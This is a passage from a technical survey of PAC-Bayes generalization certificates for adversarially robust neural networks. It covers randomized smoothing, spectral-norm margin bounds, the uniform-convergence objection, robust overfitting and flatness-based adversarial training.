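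M is correct because the inner inversion has to account for uncertainty about the posterior while the training examples stay fixed. The algorithm tests the same 300 networks on every example, so the experiment produces only 300 independent numbers, one average error per network. If half of the posterior's networks were right on every example and the other half wrong on every example, the measured error would have a standard error of √(0.25/300) ≈ 0.029 for any number of examples. Viallard and colleagues faced the reverse problem, since many perturbations of one image provide no information about other images.

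With 300 draws and δ′ = 0.01, ln(2/δ′)/M is 0.0177, and a measured error of 0.30 becomes 0.39. Dividing by 15,000 instead of M would give 0.31. The table shows the full certificate for each divisor, using n = 15,000 and an invented KL divergence of 500 (Mustafa and colleagues do not report theirs). It leaves out *a*, which would add about 0.001 or 0.002 to the error.

| How the weights are drawn | Noisy images to classify | Error after the inner step | Certificate |
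|---|---|---|---|
| 300 networks, all tested on every example | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| The same, with n as the divisor (invalid) | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 3,000 networks, all tested on every example | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| One fresh network for each example | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The design in the last row makes the printed divisor valid. Each example gets its own weight draw, so the 15,000 losses are independent and the expected value of their average is exactly Ĉ(Q). The kl inequality holds for independent losses even when their means differ, so the divisor is 15,000. This design takes 300 times less computation than the published one and gives a tighter certificate. It would be easy to implement, because one network classifies all 10,100 noisy copies of its example in a few large batches, and drawing new weights between examples takes little computation in comparison.

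### Training a network that can be certified

The prior and posterior are Gaussians with independent weights. Mustafa and colleagues train the prior's mean on part of the data, 50% for MNIST and 70% for CIFAR-10. They use the rest, 30,000 examples for MNIST and 15,000 for CIFAR-10, to train the posterior and compute the certificate. The MNIST network has two convolutional layers and about 4.8 million parameters, and the CIFAR-10 network has 13 convolutional layers and about 41 million.

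Posterior training minimizes the explicit bound (√(R̂ + c/2) + √(c/2))² instead of the kl inverse, and replaces the 0–1 loss with cross-entropy.

1. Draw one weight vector from the current posterior for a batch of 256 images.
2. For each image, draw four noise vectors and run ten steps of PGD to find a perturbation that raises the loss of the network's average output over the four noisy copies. This attack on smoothed classifiers comes from Hadi Salman and colleagues.
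3. Replace the image with noisy copies of its perturbed version.
4. Compute the loss on these copies, insert it into the explicit bound, and update the posterior's means and variances by gradient descent.

Training and certification both use noise level σ = 0.5. The attack radius grows to 1.0 over the first 10 of 100 epochs. The guarantee holds even if PGD misses the worst perturbation, because the certificate depends on the certified loss, and a poor attack only leads to a poorer posterior.

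The objective also multiplies the KL divergence by 0.1, which lets the posterior move further from the prior than it would if the bound itself were minimized. The final certificate is still valid because it uses the full divergence and the theorem holds for all posteriors, however they are found. García-Pérez and colleagues analyze this common practice theoretically under the name KL attenuation.

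A PAC-Bayes bound covers only what the weight distributions describe, so batch normalization, which rescales a network's activations using running averages, needs some care. Mustafa and colleagues freeze the running averages after training the prior, so the averages depend only on the prior's share of the data. They also remove the learnable scales and shifts.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Training and certifying the CIFAR-10 network took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The results are plotted as curves of certified error against radii from 0 to 1.4, with few numbers in the text. Mustafa and colleagues report non-vacuous bounds on both datasets, and these bounds barely exceed the certified error on a held-out test set.

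"Non-vacuous" is a weak standard for this kind of bound. Because kl(q‖1) is infinite for any q below 1, the kl inverse is always below 1, though it may be as high as 0.999. A more demanding threshold is 0.9, the error of random guessing among ten balanced classes.

The certificates' closeness to the test error suggests that Mustafa and colleagues may have divided by n rather than by 300 in the Monte Carlo term. At an error of 0.30, dividing by 300 adds 0.09 even without the KL divergence, which would be a clear gap on a plot from 0 to 1. The description "barely exceed" fits the smaller correction from dividing by n better, although this is only indirect evidence of how they computed the curves. If they did divide by n, the correct certificates are up to about 0.1 higher than the plotted ones, which makes them noticeably looser but still below 1.

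The radii are also hard to compare with those of Cohen and colleagues, because Mustafa and colleagues standardize the images and do not make clear whether they add the noise and measure the radius before or after this step. Standardizing means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. If they add the noise and measure the radius after standardizing, a radius of 1 corresponds to about 0.25 on the pixel scale.

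They take the similar generalization gaps of the two networks, which differ by 36 million parameters, as evidence that KL divergence measures complexity better than the parameter count. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the dataset, the prior's share of the data and the prior's variance also changed. Most of the learning can happen while the prior is trained on 70% of the data, and the KL divergence then stays small in a network of any size.

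### What the certificates depend on

The learned prior matters most. On MNIST, a random prior gave a worse training certificate than a learned one and a clearly larger gap between the training certificate and the bound. On CIFAR-10, the posterior trained from a random prior did no better than random guessing.

Removing the KL penalty lowered the certified training error, but the posterior moved so far from the prior that Mustafa and colleagues describe the resulting bounds as vacuous.

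The CIFAR-10 network was also sensitive to the prior's settings. Posterior training failed to converge when the prior covariance was above 0.015 per weight, and values below 0.01 gave no further improvement. Without dropout, the prior often reached nearly 0% training error while the posterior stayed at around 50%. Mustafa and colleagues suspect that the prior had overfitted. A dropout rate of 0.2 gave the best bounds.

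Choosing the covariance, dropout rate or noise level by comparing bounds requires a union bound, because each of these settings changes the prior or the loss. Viallard and colleagues included one for their 20 candidate priors, but the theorem of Mustafa and colleagues has no such term. The omission is small, since even 1,000 candidate settings would add only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the numerator, or about 0.0005 after division by 15,000. The same correction applies to a reader who picks a radius after looking at the curve.

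Mustafa and colleagues expected adversarial training to improve the training certificate but widen the generalization gap, since it imposes a harder constraint. The certificate improved, but the gap hardly changed. They conclude that the KL penalty and adversarial training are compatible for smoothed classifiers. Training against stronger attacks did worsen the bounds at radii ε below 0.2.

Lowering the noise from σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.25 improved the bounds at small radii, but they collapsed at 0.7 and above. The sampling cap explains part of this collapse. With 10,000 samples at σ = 0.25, no certified radius can exceed 0.8, and to reach 0.7, a network may misclassify only about ten of an example's 10,000 noisy copies.

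In another experiment, Mustafa and colleagues trained networks without input noise and smoothed them only for certification, with σ = 0.25. The naturally trained networks failed to give reasonable certificates, which is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' advice to train on noisy images.

They also attacked unsmoothed networks with PGD and compared the error with the certified error of smoothed ones. The PGD error was consistently higher, even though it is a lower bound on the worst-case error and the certified error is an upper bound. This is strong evidence that smoothing helps. Mustafa and colleagues also take it as evidence that a posterior rarely consists mostly of robust networks, but they describe the attacked networks as deterministic, and attacks on fixed networks do not measure the effect of weight noise.

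### The claim to be first

Mustafa and colleagues describe their certificates as the first non-vacuous generalization bounds for neural networks in adversarial settings. Whether that is true depends on whether the averaged risk counts as adversarial, because Viallard and colleagues had computed non-vacuous bounds on it two years earlier.

The 2021 bounds cover votes of decision trees and do not bound the robust risk, so the claim of Mustafa and colleagues holds for PAC-Bayes bounds on the worst-case risk of deep networks. In 2021, *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* noted that no one had yet published results on the generalization gap of randomized smoothing under attack.

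Held-out data can also be used to bound robust risk, without a prior or a posterior. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, choosing the best of several noise levels. If those images are a random sample, the kl inequality for a single classifier, with a union bound over three noise levels, bounds the smoothed network's robust risk at about 0.59 with 99% probability, on a harder dataset than CIFAR-10. The advantage of the PAC-Bayes certificate is that the examples in the bound can also train the posterior.

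That advantage comes with a much looser bound. Suppose a single smoothed CIFAR-10 network, trained on 35,000 examples, has a certified error of 0.30 on the other 15,000. The held-out bound is then about 0.31 and needs only one network. At the same certified error and the hypothetical divergence of 500, the PAC-Bayes certificate is 0.52 with the published design, or 0.44 with one fresh network per example. For the certificate to match the held-out bound, posterior training would have to reduce the certified error by well over 0.1. García-Pérez and colleagues also find that, for clean risk, the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks remain significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split.

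### Other norms, larger datasets and later work

Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness within an ℓ2 ball. Since an ℓ∞ ball of radius r in d dimensions lies inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r√d, an ℓ2 certificate also covers small ℓ∞ perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with pixels between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, which is feasible at σ = 0.5. The usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which exceeds the sampling cap of 1.6, so even a network that never errs under noise could not be certified at that radius. Mustafa and colleagues propose extending their method to other norms with the noise distributions of Greg Yang and colleagues, but they computed certificates only for ℓ2.

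Certified training, another approach for ℓ∞ perturbations, minimizes a verifier's upper bound on the loss. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for such methods, measures certified accuracy on a dataset, which does not by itself bound the risk. A PAC-Bayes bound could use the same verifiers for its training term if they remained accurate for networks drawn from the posterior.

Larger datasets mostly increase the computing time. CERTIFY took 110 seconds per ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies, so it would take about 11 seconds with 10,000. At that speed, testing 300 networks on 15,000 images would take more than a year and a half on one such graphics card, compared with about two days for one fresh network per image. Faster certification would help, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* notes that the existing speed-ups still need extensive sampling or additional assumptions, and that one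 of them, which predicts the class counts with a learned model, has no formal guarantee. The harder problem may be to find a posterior at this scale that is wide enough for a small KL divergence and whose networks still classify noisy images well.

No later PAC-Bayes certificate for the worst-case risk of a deep network seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives PAC-Bayes certificates for standard and adversarial risk, but only for linear regression. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) computes upper and lower bounds on adversarial risk from the training set without PAC-Bayes. Because a trained predictor can overfit, it uses the adversarial complexity, a broader count of training points than the one used for the empirical adversarial risk. If this count stays fixed as the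 training set size n grows, the gap between the bounds shrinks like 1/n.

*Concave Certificates* (2026) measures the train–test gap of convolutional networks trained adversarially on 1,000 MNIST images under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, and finds that the gap does not grow sharply with depth and width.

For language models, *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) tests whether each of m held-out calibration examples can be certified against random perturbations, with a tolerated failure rate φ. If a share q passes, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the model handles a randomly perturbed new example correctly with probability at least (1 − φ)(q − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m))), where ψ is the probability that the bound fails. With 1,000 calibration examples, 90% of them certified, and ψ = 0.01, this lower bound is about 0.85(1 − φ). The result bounds risk averaged over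 random perturbations, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for a harmful one.

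## Norm-based robust bounds for a single fixed network

The certificates so far do not cover a single network with fixed weights. If the random draw of the weights barely changes a network's outputs, the fixed and the random classifier make nearly the same predictions, and a bound for one gives a bound for the other. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) uses this idea to bound the clean risk of a fixed network in terms of the norms of its weight matrices. Later work extends this bound to robust risk.

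### From a noisy network to a fixed one

The margin of a network on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest rival score. Write R̂(w, γ) for the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less. The posterior Q adds random noise to the trained weights w. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise moves every output by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, for all w at once,

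R(w) ≤ R̂(w, γ) + 4 √( [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(6n/δ) ] / (n − 1) ).

The proof compares the fixed network with its noisy neighbours twice, once on unseen data and once on the training data.

1. Discard every noise draw that moves some output by γ/4 or more. The remaining draws form a new posterior Q′, which keeps at least half of the original probability.
2. Two scores that each move by less than γ/4 change their difference by less than γ/2. Wherever the fixed network errs, every network in Q′ therefore has a margin below γ/2.
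3. "A margin of γ/2 or less" is a loss of 0 or 1, so a PAC-Bayes bound limits its average on unseen data.
4. On the training data, whenever a network in Q′ has a margin of γ/2 or less, the fixed network has a margin below γ. The training term is therefore at most R̂(w, γ).
5. Discarding up to half of the probability raises the KL divergence to at most 2(KL(Q‖P) + 1), which the larger constant in front of the root absorbs.

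The bound for the fixed network uses a stricter training error. With a margin of γ = 1, an example counts as an error even if the correct class leads by 0.8.

Because the condition must hold for every input in the domain, the noise must be small enough for the most sensitive one, which may not resemble any real image.

### The formula in spectral and Frobenius norms

Neyshabur and colleagues use two norms of a weight matrix W to find out how much noise a network tolerates. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

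Consider a network with L layers of at most h units, inputs of Euclidean length at most B, and ReLU activations, which replace negative values by zero. If the noise matrix Uᵢ in each layer has a spectral norm of at most ‖Wᵢ‖₂/L, the output moves by at most

e · B · ( ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂ ) · ( sum over layers of ‖Uᵢ‖₂/‖Wᵢ‖₂ ).

The input to layer i has norm at most B times the product of the spectral norms of the earlier layers. The noise in layer i creates an error proportional to that norm, and the later layers can multiply the error by at most the product of their own spectral norms. Because those layers are noisy too, the error can grow by a further factor of at most (1 + 1/L)^L, which never exceeds e.

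With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s on every weight, all the noise matrices have spectral norms below s√(2h ln(4Lh)) with probability at least 1/2. Neyshabur and colleagues pick s so that the output moves by at most γ/4. Their prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with the same s, so the KL divergence is at most the squared length of the weight vector divided by 2s². The result is

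R(w) ≤ R̂(w, γ) + O( √( [ B² L² h ln(Lh) Φ(w) + ln(Ln/δ) ] / (γ² n) ) ),

where

Φ(w) = ( product of all ‖Wᵢ‖₂² ) · ( sum over layers of ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖₂² )

is the spectral complexity of the network, and O(·) hides a constant factor.

The prior must not depend on the norms of the trained weights, but s does. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore fix a grid of values of s in advance and take a union bound over the grid. They also note that Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved a similar bound by another method, and that the improved version of that bound is strictly better than their own.

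### Bounds against particular attacks

The worst perturbation changes with the weights. Suppose a two-class network gives scores of 5.0 and 4.7 at one edge of the allowed ball and 1.0 and 0.69 at the opposite edge. The smallest margin is 0.30, at the first edge. If a tiny weight change turns the first pair into 5.01 and 4.69, the smallest margin becomes 0.31, at the second edge. No score at any fixed input has moved by more than 0.01, but the first score at the worst-case input has dropped from 5.0 to 1.0.

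Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, prevent such jumps with extra conditions. They bound the error under three specific attacks:

- the fast gradient method (FGM), a single step of length ε along the gradient of the loss with respect to the input,
- the projected gradient method (PGM), a form of PGD,
- Wasserstein risk minimization (WRM), which has no fixed radius and instead subtracts a penalty for the squared length of the perturbation.

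The bounds for FGM and PGM attacks assume that the loss gradient has norm at least κ > 0 at every point within ε of the data and for every label. These attacks follow the gradient's direction, which a small change in the weights can alter greatly when the gradient is very short. The bounds also assume smooth activations, which excludes ReLU.

For FGM, the bound replaces B by B + ε and multiplies Φ(w) by (1 + C)², where

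C = (ε/κ) · ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂ · ( ‖W₁‖₂ + ‖W₁‖₂‖W₂‖₂ + … + ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂ ).

The gradient condition is hard to satisfy with cross-entropy, because its gradient nearly vanishes when the network is confidently right. In a two-class problem with a margin of 10, the slope of the loss is about 0.00005. Farnia and colleagues plot gradient lengths at the training points of a spectrally normalized network and find them compatible with the condition, but the theorem requires the condition to hold on the whole neighbourhood of the data.

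Even where the conditions hold, the bound limits only the error under the attack it names, like the PGD-based bounds discussed earlier.

### Bounding the change in the robust margin

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, avoid the jumping attack by tracking the smallest margin over the ball instead of the outputs at the attacked input. In the example above, that margin changes only from 0.30 to 0.31.

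Their key step is simple. For a fixed example, let m(v) and m′(v) be one class's score minus another's at perturbation v, under weight vectors w and w′. Suppose m(v) and m′(v) differ by at most c for every allowed v.

1. Let v′ be the perturbation that minimizes m′.
2. The minimum of m is at most m(v′), since v′ is one of the allowed perturbations.
3. By assumption m(v′) ≤ m′(v′) + c, and m′(v′) is the minimum of m′.
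4. The minimum of m is therefore at most the minimum of m′ plus c. Exchanging the roles of w and w′ gives the reverse inequality.

So the two minima differ by at most c, however far apart the two worst perturbations lie. The value of c comes from the clean argument of Neyshabur and colleagues, applied to inputs of length at most B + ε. With R̂_ε(w, γ) for the share of training examples whose robust margin is γ or less, Xiao and colleagues obtain

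R_ε(w) ≤ R̂_ε(w, γ) + O( √( [ (B + ε)² L² h ln(Lh) Φ(w) + ln(Ln/δ) ] / (γ² n) ) ).

This bound holds for ReLU networks and for every attack within the ball, without any gradient condition. At ε = 0, it reduces to the clean bound.

PGD can still underestimate the training term, but a fixed network requires no averaging over weight draws. At one second each, verifying 50,000 training examples would take about 14 hours, compared with the 143 years estimated earlier for a stochastic classifier.

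The same lemma covers attacks that aren't defined by a norm ball. If the attacker may replace each input x by any element of a set that depends on x, the largest length of any input in these sets replaces B + ε. Rotating an image hardly changes its length, so the bound on the complexity term is almost the same under rotation attacks as without an attack. For ℓ∞ perturbations, B and ε are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and the theorem multiplies their sum by the square root of the input dimension. With CIFAR-10 pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 8/255, allowing the attack raises this product by about 3%.

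### A worked example

Take a network with 5 layers of width 500, a spectral norm of 2 in every layer, and ratios ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖₂² that sum to 50. Let B = 10, ε = 0.5, γ = 1 and n = 50,000. The spectral complexity is (2⁵)² × 50 = 51,200. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the complexity term of Xiao and colleagues is

√( 10.5² × 5² × 500 × 51,200 / 50,000 ) ≈ 1,190.

A bound of about 1,200 on an error probability is vacuous by three orders of magnitude. It is vacuous even without the perturbation, since setting ε = 0 lowers it only to about 1,130. The table shows variations of the example, with the ratios split evenly over the layers.

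| Version of the example | Complexity term |
|---|---|
| As stated | 1,190 |
| No perturbation (ε = 0) | 1,130 |
| Constants and logarithm from the proof included | about 430,000 |
| A residual connection around every layer | 6,000 |
| FGM bound of Farnia and colleagues, with the largest possible κ | 38,000 |
| Spectral norms shrunk until (B + ε) times their product equals γ | 3.5 |
| Parameter-counting bound, √(L²h²/n) | 11 |

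The last row comes from the VC dimension, which Neyshabur and colleagues use as their benchmark. It doesn't depend on the weights, yet it is a hundred times smaller than the norm-based term. The norm-based term is smaller only if the spectral norms are small, but once their product falls much below γ/(B + ε), no example can reach a margin of γ and the training term becomes 1. Even at that limit, the norm-based term is 3.5.

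In the FGM row, κ is 32, because the product of the spectral norms limits the length of the gradient. This makes C = 31 and the bound 32 times larger. Xiao and colleagues restate this result without the square on 1 + C, which makes the bound look smaller than it is. The PGM bound is far worse, because C exceeds 10¹³ with 15 steps of length 2ε/15, as in the experiments of Farnia and colleagues.

Most of these numbers follow from the noise level. In the example, the proof allows weight noise with a standard deviation of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, some 30,000 times smaller than a typical weight. The prior is centered at zero with the same standard deviation, so the KL divergence is around 6 × 10¹⁴. The noise must be this small because the proof assumes that some input is stretched as much as possible by every layer, and the error from each layer's noise is stretched as much as possible by the layers after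 it.

The values are still larger for trained networks. Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, both conventionally and adversarially on three image datasets. The gaps below are the measured differences between training and test error.

| Dataset | Clean gap | Clean bound | Robust gap | Robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 9.67% | 3.23 × 10⁴ |
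| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 51.41% | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | 3.41 × 10¹¹ | 78.82% | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

The change from B to B + ε can't account for a 45-fold increase on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase to the weights, since adversarial training produces a much larger spectral complexity, and they suggest this probably contributes to the wide robust gap. Their earlier workshop paper, *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023), instead attributed the increase to the interaction between ε and the spectral complexity. The formula supports the later explanation, because for given weights and margin, ε multiplies the complexity term by (B + ε)/B, whatever the spectral complexity is.

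### The uniform-convergence objection

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that the bounds of Neyshabur and of Bartlett grew with the sample size n while the test error fell, a problem that smaller constants would not fix. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST samples of different sizes, each until it classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43), while the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n and the bounds grew at least like n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error would thus fall to about 30% of its original value while the bounds grew more than sixfold.

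This happened with a batch size of 1, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports no strong evidence for the natural suspicion that the networks have large margins only near their training points.

Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the technique of proving that training error and risk are close for every classifier in a set at once. They construct a problem in which it must fail. Each input has a few signal coordinates that determine its class and D Gaussian noise coordinates. One gradient step on n examples gives a linear classifier whose noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label of −1 or +1.

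On any example, the signal adds 4 to the margin. On a training example, the classifier's memorization of that example's noise adds about 32. On a fresh example, the noise adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(n/D). If D = 1,000n, this standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier misclassifies roughly 4 in 100,000 fresh examples. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a sample with the same distribution as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric, but the same classifier gets every example in it wrong, with margins of about 4 − 32 = −28.

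The kl bound shows how this affects PAC-Bayes.

1. The bound fails on at most a share δ of samples, so with probability at least 1 − 2δ it holds for both the original and the reversed sample.
2. Let Q be a posterior concentrated around the classifier that was trained on the original sample. On the reversed sample, its training error is about 1 and its risk is about 0.00004. The kl between them is about 10.
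3. The complexity term [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n must therefore be at least about 10.
4. The KL divergence does not depend on which sample one evaluates, so the same term appears in the bound for the original sample. There the training error is 0, and the certificate exceeds 0.999.

Nagarajan and Kolter prove in general that even a set containing only the classifiers the algorithm actually learns gives a nearly vacuous bound. They report that PAC-Bayes bounds share this limit, and no choice of prior avoids it.

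Certifying a different classifier avoids this problem. With the noise weights set to zero, the classifier still has a small test error and a good bound. A stochastic classifier can do this by centring its posterior elsewhere, but the margin argument does not allow it, because it requires the noisy networks to agree closely with the fixed one on every input. The robust bounds have the same problem, because robust risk is never below clean risk.

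The construction is artificial, but Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a trained network. They drew two classes from spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a two-layer ReLU network on up to 65,000 points. Its test error fell as the sample grew, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point. Their results leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks with explicit regularization such as weight decay, and their paper does not examine adversarial training.

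### Whether a vacuous bound can still rank networks

Defenders of norm-based bounds can answer that a large bound may still be useful if it ranks networks correctly or identifies a quantity that training should control.

The VGG-19 results give some support for using the bound to rank networks. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs among the six networks, the network with the larger bound also has the larger gap. Much of this agreement only reflects that the datasets get harder from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. Within each dataset, the bound is correctly larger for the adversarially trained network, but the sizes of the increases are misleading. The robust gap is 8.6 times the clean gap on MNIST and 3.3 times on CIFAR-100, while the bound increases by a factor of 2.4 on MNIST and 49 on CIFAR-100.

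Nagarajan and Kolter's results are evidence against using these bounds to rank networks, since their bounds put networks trained on more data in the wrong order. In a larger study of clean error in 2019, Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained over 10,000 convolutional networks with varied hyperparameters and found that a measure based on the product of spectral norms correlated negatively with generalization. There is no obvious reason why a robust bound built on the same product would avoid this problem.

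The evidence for regularizers is stronger. Farnia and colleagues cap the spectral norm of each layer during training. On CIFAR-10, this raised the test accuracy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, by 9 percentage points under FGM, 11 under PGM and 4 under WRM. With FGM training, the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed from 44 to 30 points.

But the bound poorly predicted the size of the cap's effect. The cap tightened the bounds by a factor of about 100,000 for FGM and PGM training and about 100 for conventional training, yet the conventionally trained network had a test accuracy of 79% with and without it. The theory suggested what to limit, but Farnia and colleagues chose the cap's value on 500 validation examples rather than by minimizing the bound.

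### Smoothed majority votes and graph networks

Jin and colleagues apply the margin argument to a majority vote between two classes, in which each voter sees noisy weights and a noisy input. Their condition is stricter than that of Neyshabur and colleagues. They require that, with probability at least 1/2, the weight noise alone and the weight and input noise together each change every output by less than γ/8 on every input. The vote's risk is then at most its training error at margin γ plus a norm-based complexity term, and the same bound holds for any perturbation within a certified radius.

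The training term uses unperturbed examples, so computing it requires neither an attack nor a verifier. However, the user can't choose the radius, because the theorem sets it. The radius depends on the spectral norms and can differ between inputs.

The noise condition probably keeps the radius tiny. With the norms of the worked example, a network can lengthen input noise 32-fold, so the norm argument allows noise of length 0.004. On a CIFAR-10 image this corresponds to σ ≈ 0.00007, whereas Mustafa and colleagues used σ = 0.5 for their certificates. Jin and colleagues set the two noise levels equal for convenience, which would make σ even smaller. Their theorem omits its constants, and their experiments test the spectral regularizer it suggests.

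In 2020, Renjie Liao and colleagues extended the clean bound of Neyshabur and colleagues to graph neural networks, which classify data such as molecules. Each layer of these networks mixes the features of neighbouring nodes before applying its weights. The extended bound depends on the spectral norms and on the largest number of neighbours of any node. On several real datasets, it was tighter than earlier bounds.

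Tan Sun and Junhong Lin proved robust versions in 2024. Their bounds replace the exponential dependence on the number of neighbours with the spectral norm of the mixing matrix, and add a factor for the size of the perturbation. They also contain the product of the layers' spectral norms, so their values are probably as large as those in the worked example. The lemma about the two minima applies directly if the attacker changes only the node features. An attacker who adds or removes edges also changes the mixing matrix, so the limit on the effect of weight noise would have to hold for every graph the attacker could produce.

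## Flatness terms from PAC-Bayes in adversarial training

Norm-based bounds are huge because they assume that weight noise has its worst effect on every input. One can instead measure how much the adversarial training loss rises when noise is added to the weights. The weights are called flat if the loss rises little and sharp if it rises a lot. Several training methods penalize sharpness, mainly to counter robust overfitting.

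### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The robust test error was 43.2% shortly after the first cut but rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the robust training loss kept falling. The same happened on other datasets, as the table shows for PGD training.

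| Dataset and radius | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Clean test error at those two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2%, 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9%, 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3%, 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3%, 45.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0%, 50.5% |

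The clean error fell slightly while the robust error rose on every dataset except ImageNet, so someone monitoring only clean accuracy would have kept training. The lowest errors are a little optimistic because Rice and colleagues picked them on the test set. But with 10,000 test images the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, so this selection can't explain a difference of 8.2 points.

Smoother learning-rate schedules only smoothed the curve, and their best checkpoints were worse. Larger networks reached lower robust errors but still overfitted. Data augmentation and weight penalties did no better than early stopping. Only training with additional unlabelled data did better, and only at some epochs. With early stopping alone, plain PGD training matched TRADES, a later method that penalizes differences between the network's predictions on clean and perturbed inputs.

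In catastrophic overfitting, a network learns to resist only the weak one-step attack used in training, and a stronger attack on the training examples reveals the failure. Rice and colleagues stress that robust overfitting, by contrast, cannot be detected from the training examples, because the network does resist the attack there. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the training term therefore falls while the robust risk rises, so only the complexity term can reflect the problem.

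Xu and Zhang saw the same pattern in 2026 with a smaller ResNet-18 and the same learning-rate cuts.

### From weight noise to the trace of the Hessian

Let L̂(w) be the average adversarial loss on the training set for a network with weights w. Let g be its gradient with respect to w, and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The posterior is the distribution of w + u, where u is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance Σ.

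1. To second order, L̂(w + u) ≈ L̂(w) + g·u + ½uᵀHu.
2. The average of g·u is zero, because the noise has mean zero.
3. The quadratic term uᵀHu equals Tr(Huuᵀ), where the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average of uuᵀ is Σ, so the average of the quadratic term is Tr(HΣ).

The stochastic classifier's training loss is therefore about L̂(w) + ½Tr(HΣ). If the noise is independent across weights and has standard deviation s in each, the second term is (s²/2)·Tr(H), where Tr(H) is the sum of the loss's curvatures along each weight's axis.

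The additive bound given earlier also contains KL(Q‖P)/β. For a prior centred at zero with standard deviation s₀ in each of m weights,

KL(Q‖P) = ( ‖w‖² + Tr(Σ) )/(2s₀²) − ½ ln det Σ + m ln s₀ − m/2.

Wider noise raises ½Tr(HΣ) but also raises ln det Σ, which lowers the divergence. In a direction with curvature λ > 0, the variance that best balances the two is 1/(βλ + 1/s₀²). The noise should thus be narrow in sharp directions and nearly as wide as the prior in flat ones. With this choice, the bound on the average adversarial loss is approximately

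L̂(w) + ‖w‖²/(2βs₀²) + (1/2β) · ( sum over directions of ln(1 + βλs₀²) ) + βC²/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/β,

where C is the largest possible loss. The second term is ordinary weight decay, and the third is the price of curvature.

When βλs₀² is small, ln(1 + βλs₀²) ≈ βλs₀², and the third term is approximately (s₀²/2)·Tr(H). Since ln(1 + z) never exceeds z, this trace expression is an upper bound on the third term, but it is loose in sharp directions. With β = 10,000 and s₀ = 0.01, a direction of curvature 100 contributes 0.00023 to the third term and 0.005 to the trace expression.

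The Hessian of an adversarial loss is hard to compute because the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Xu and Zhang hold the perturbation fixed, as is common. This can underestimate the curvature in any direction but never overestimate it, because the adversarial loss equals the fixed-perturbation loss at the current weights and is never below it elsewhere.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

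Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang introduced adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) in 2020. It replaces the average over weight noise with a maximum:

minimize over w: max over allowed u of the average over training examples of max{ loss(w + u, x + v, y) : ‖v‖ ≤ ε }.

For each batch, PGD finds the input perturbations v. A gradient step then finds a weight perturbation u that raises the loss on the perturbed inputs. The norm of u in each layer is limited relative to the norm of that layer's weights. The optimizer computes its update at w + u and applies it to w.

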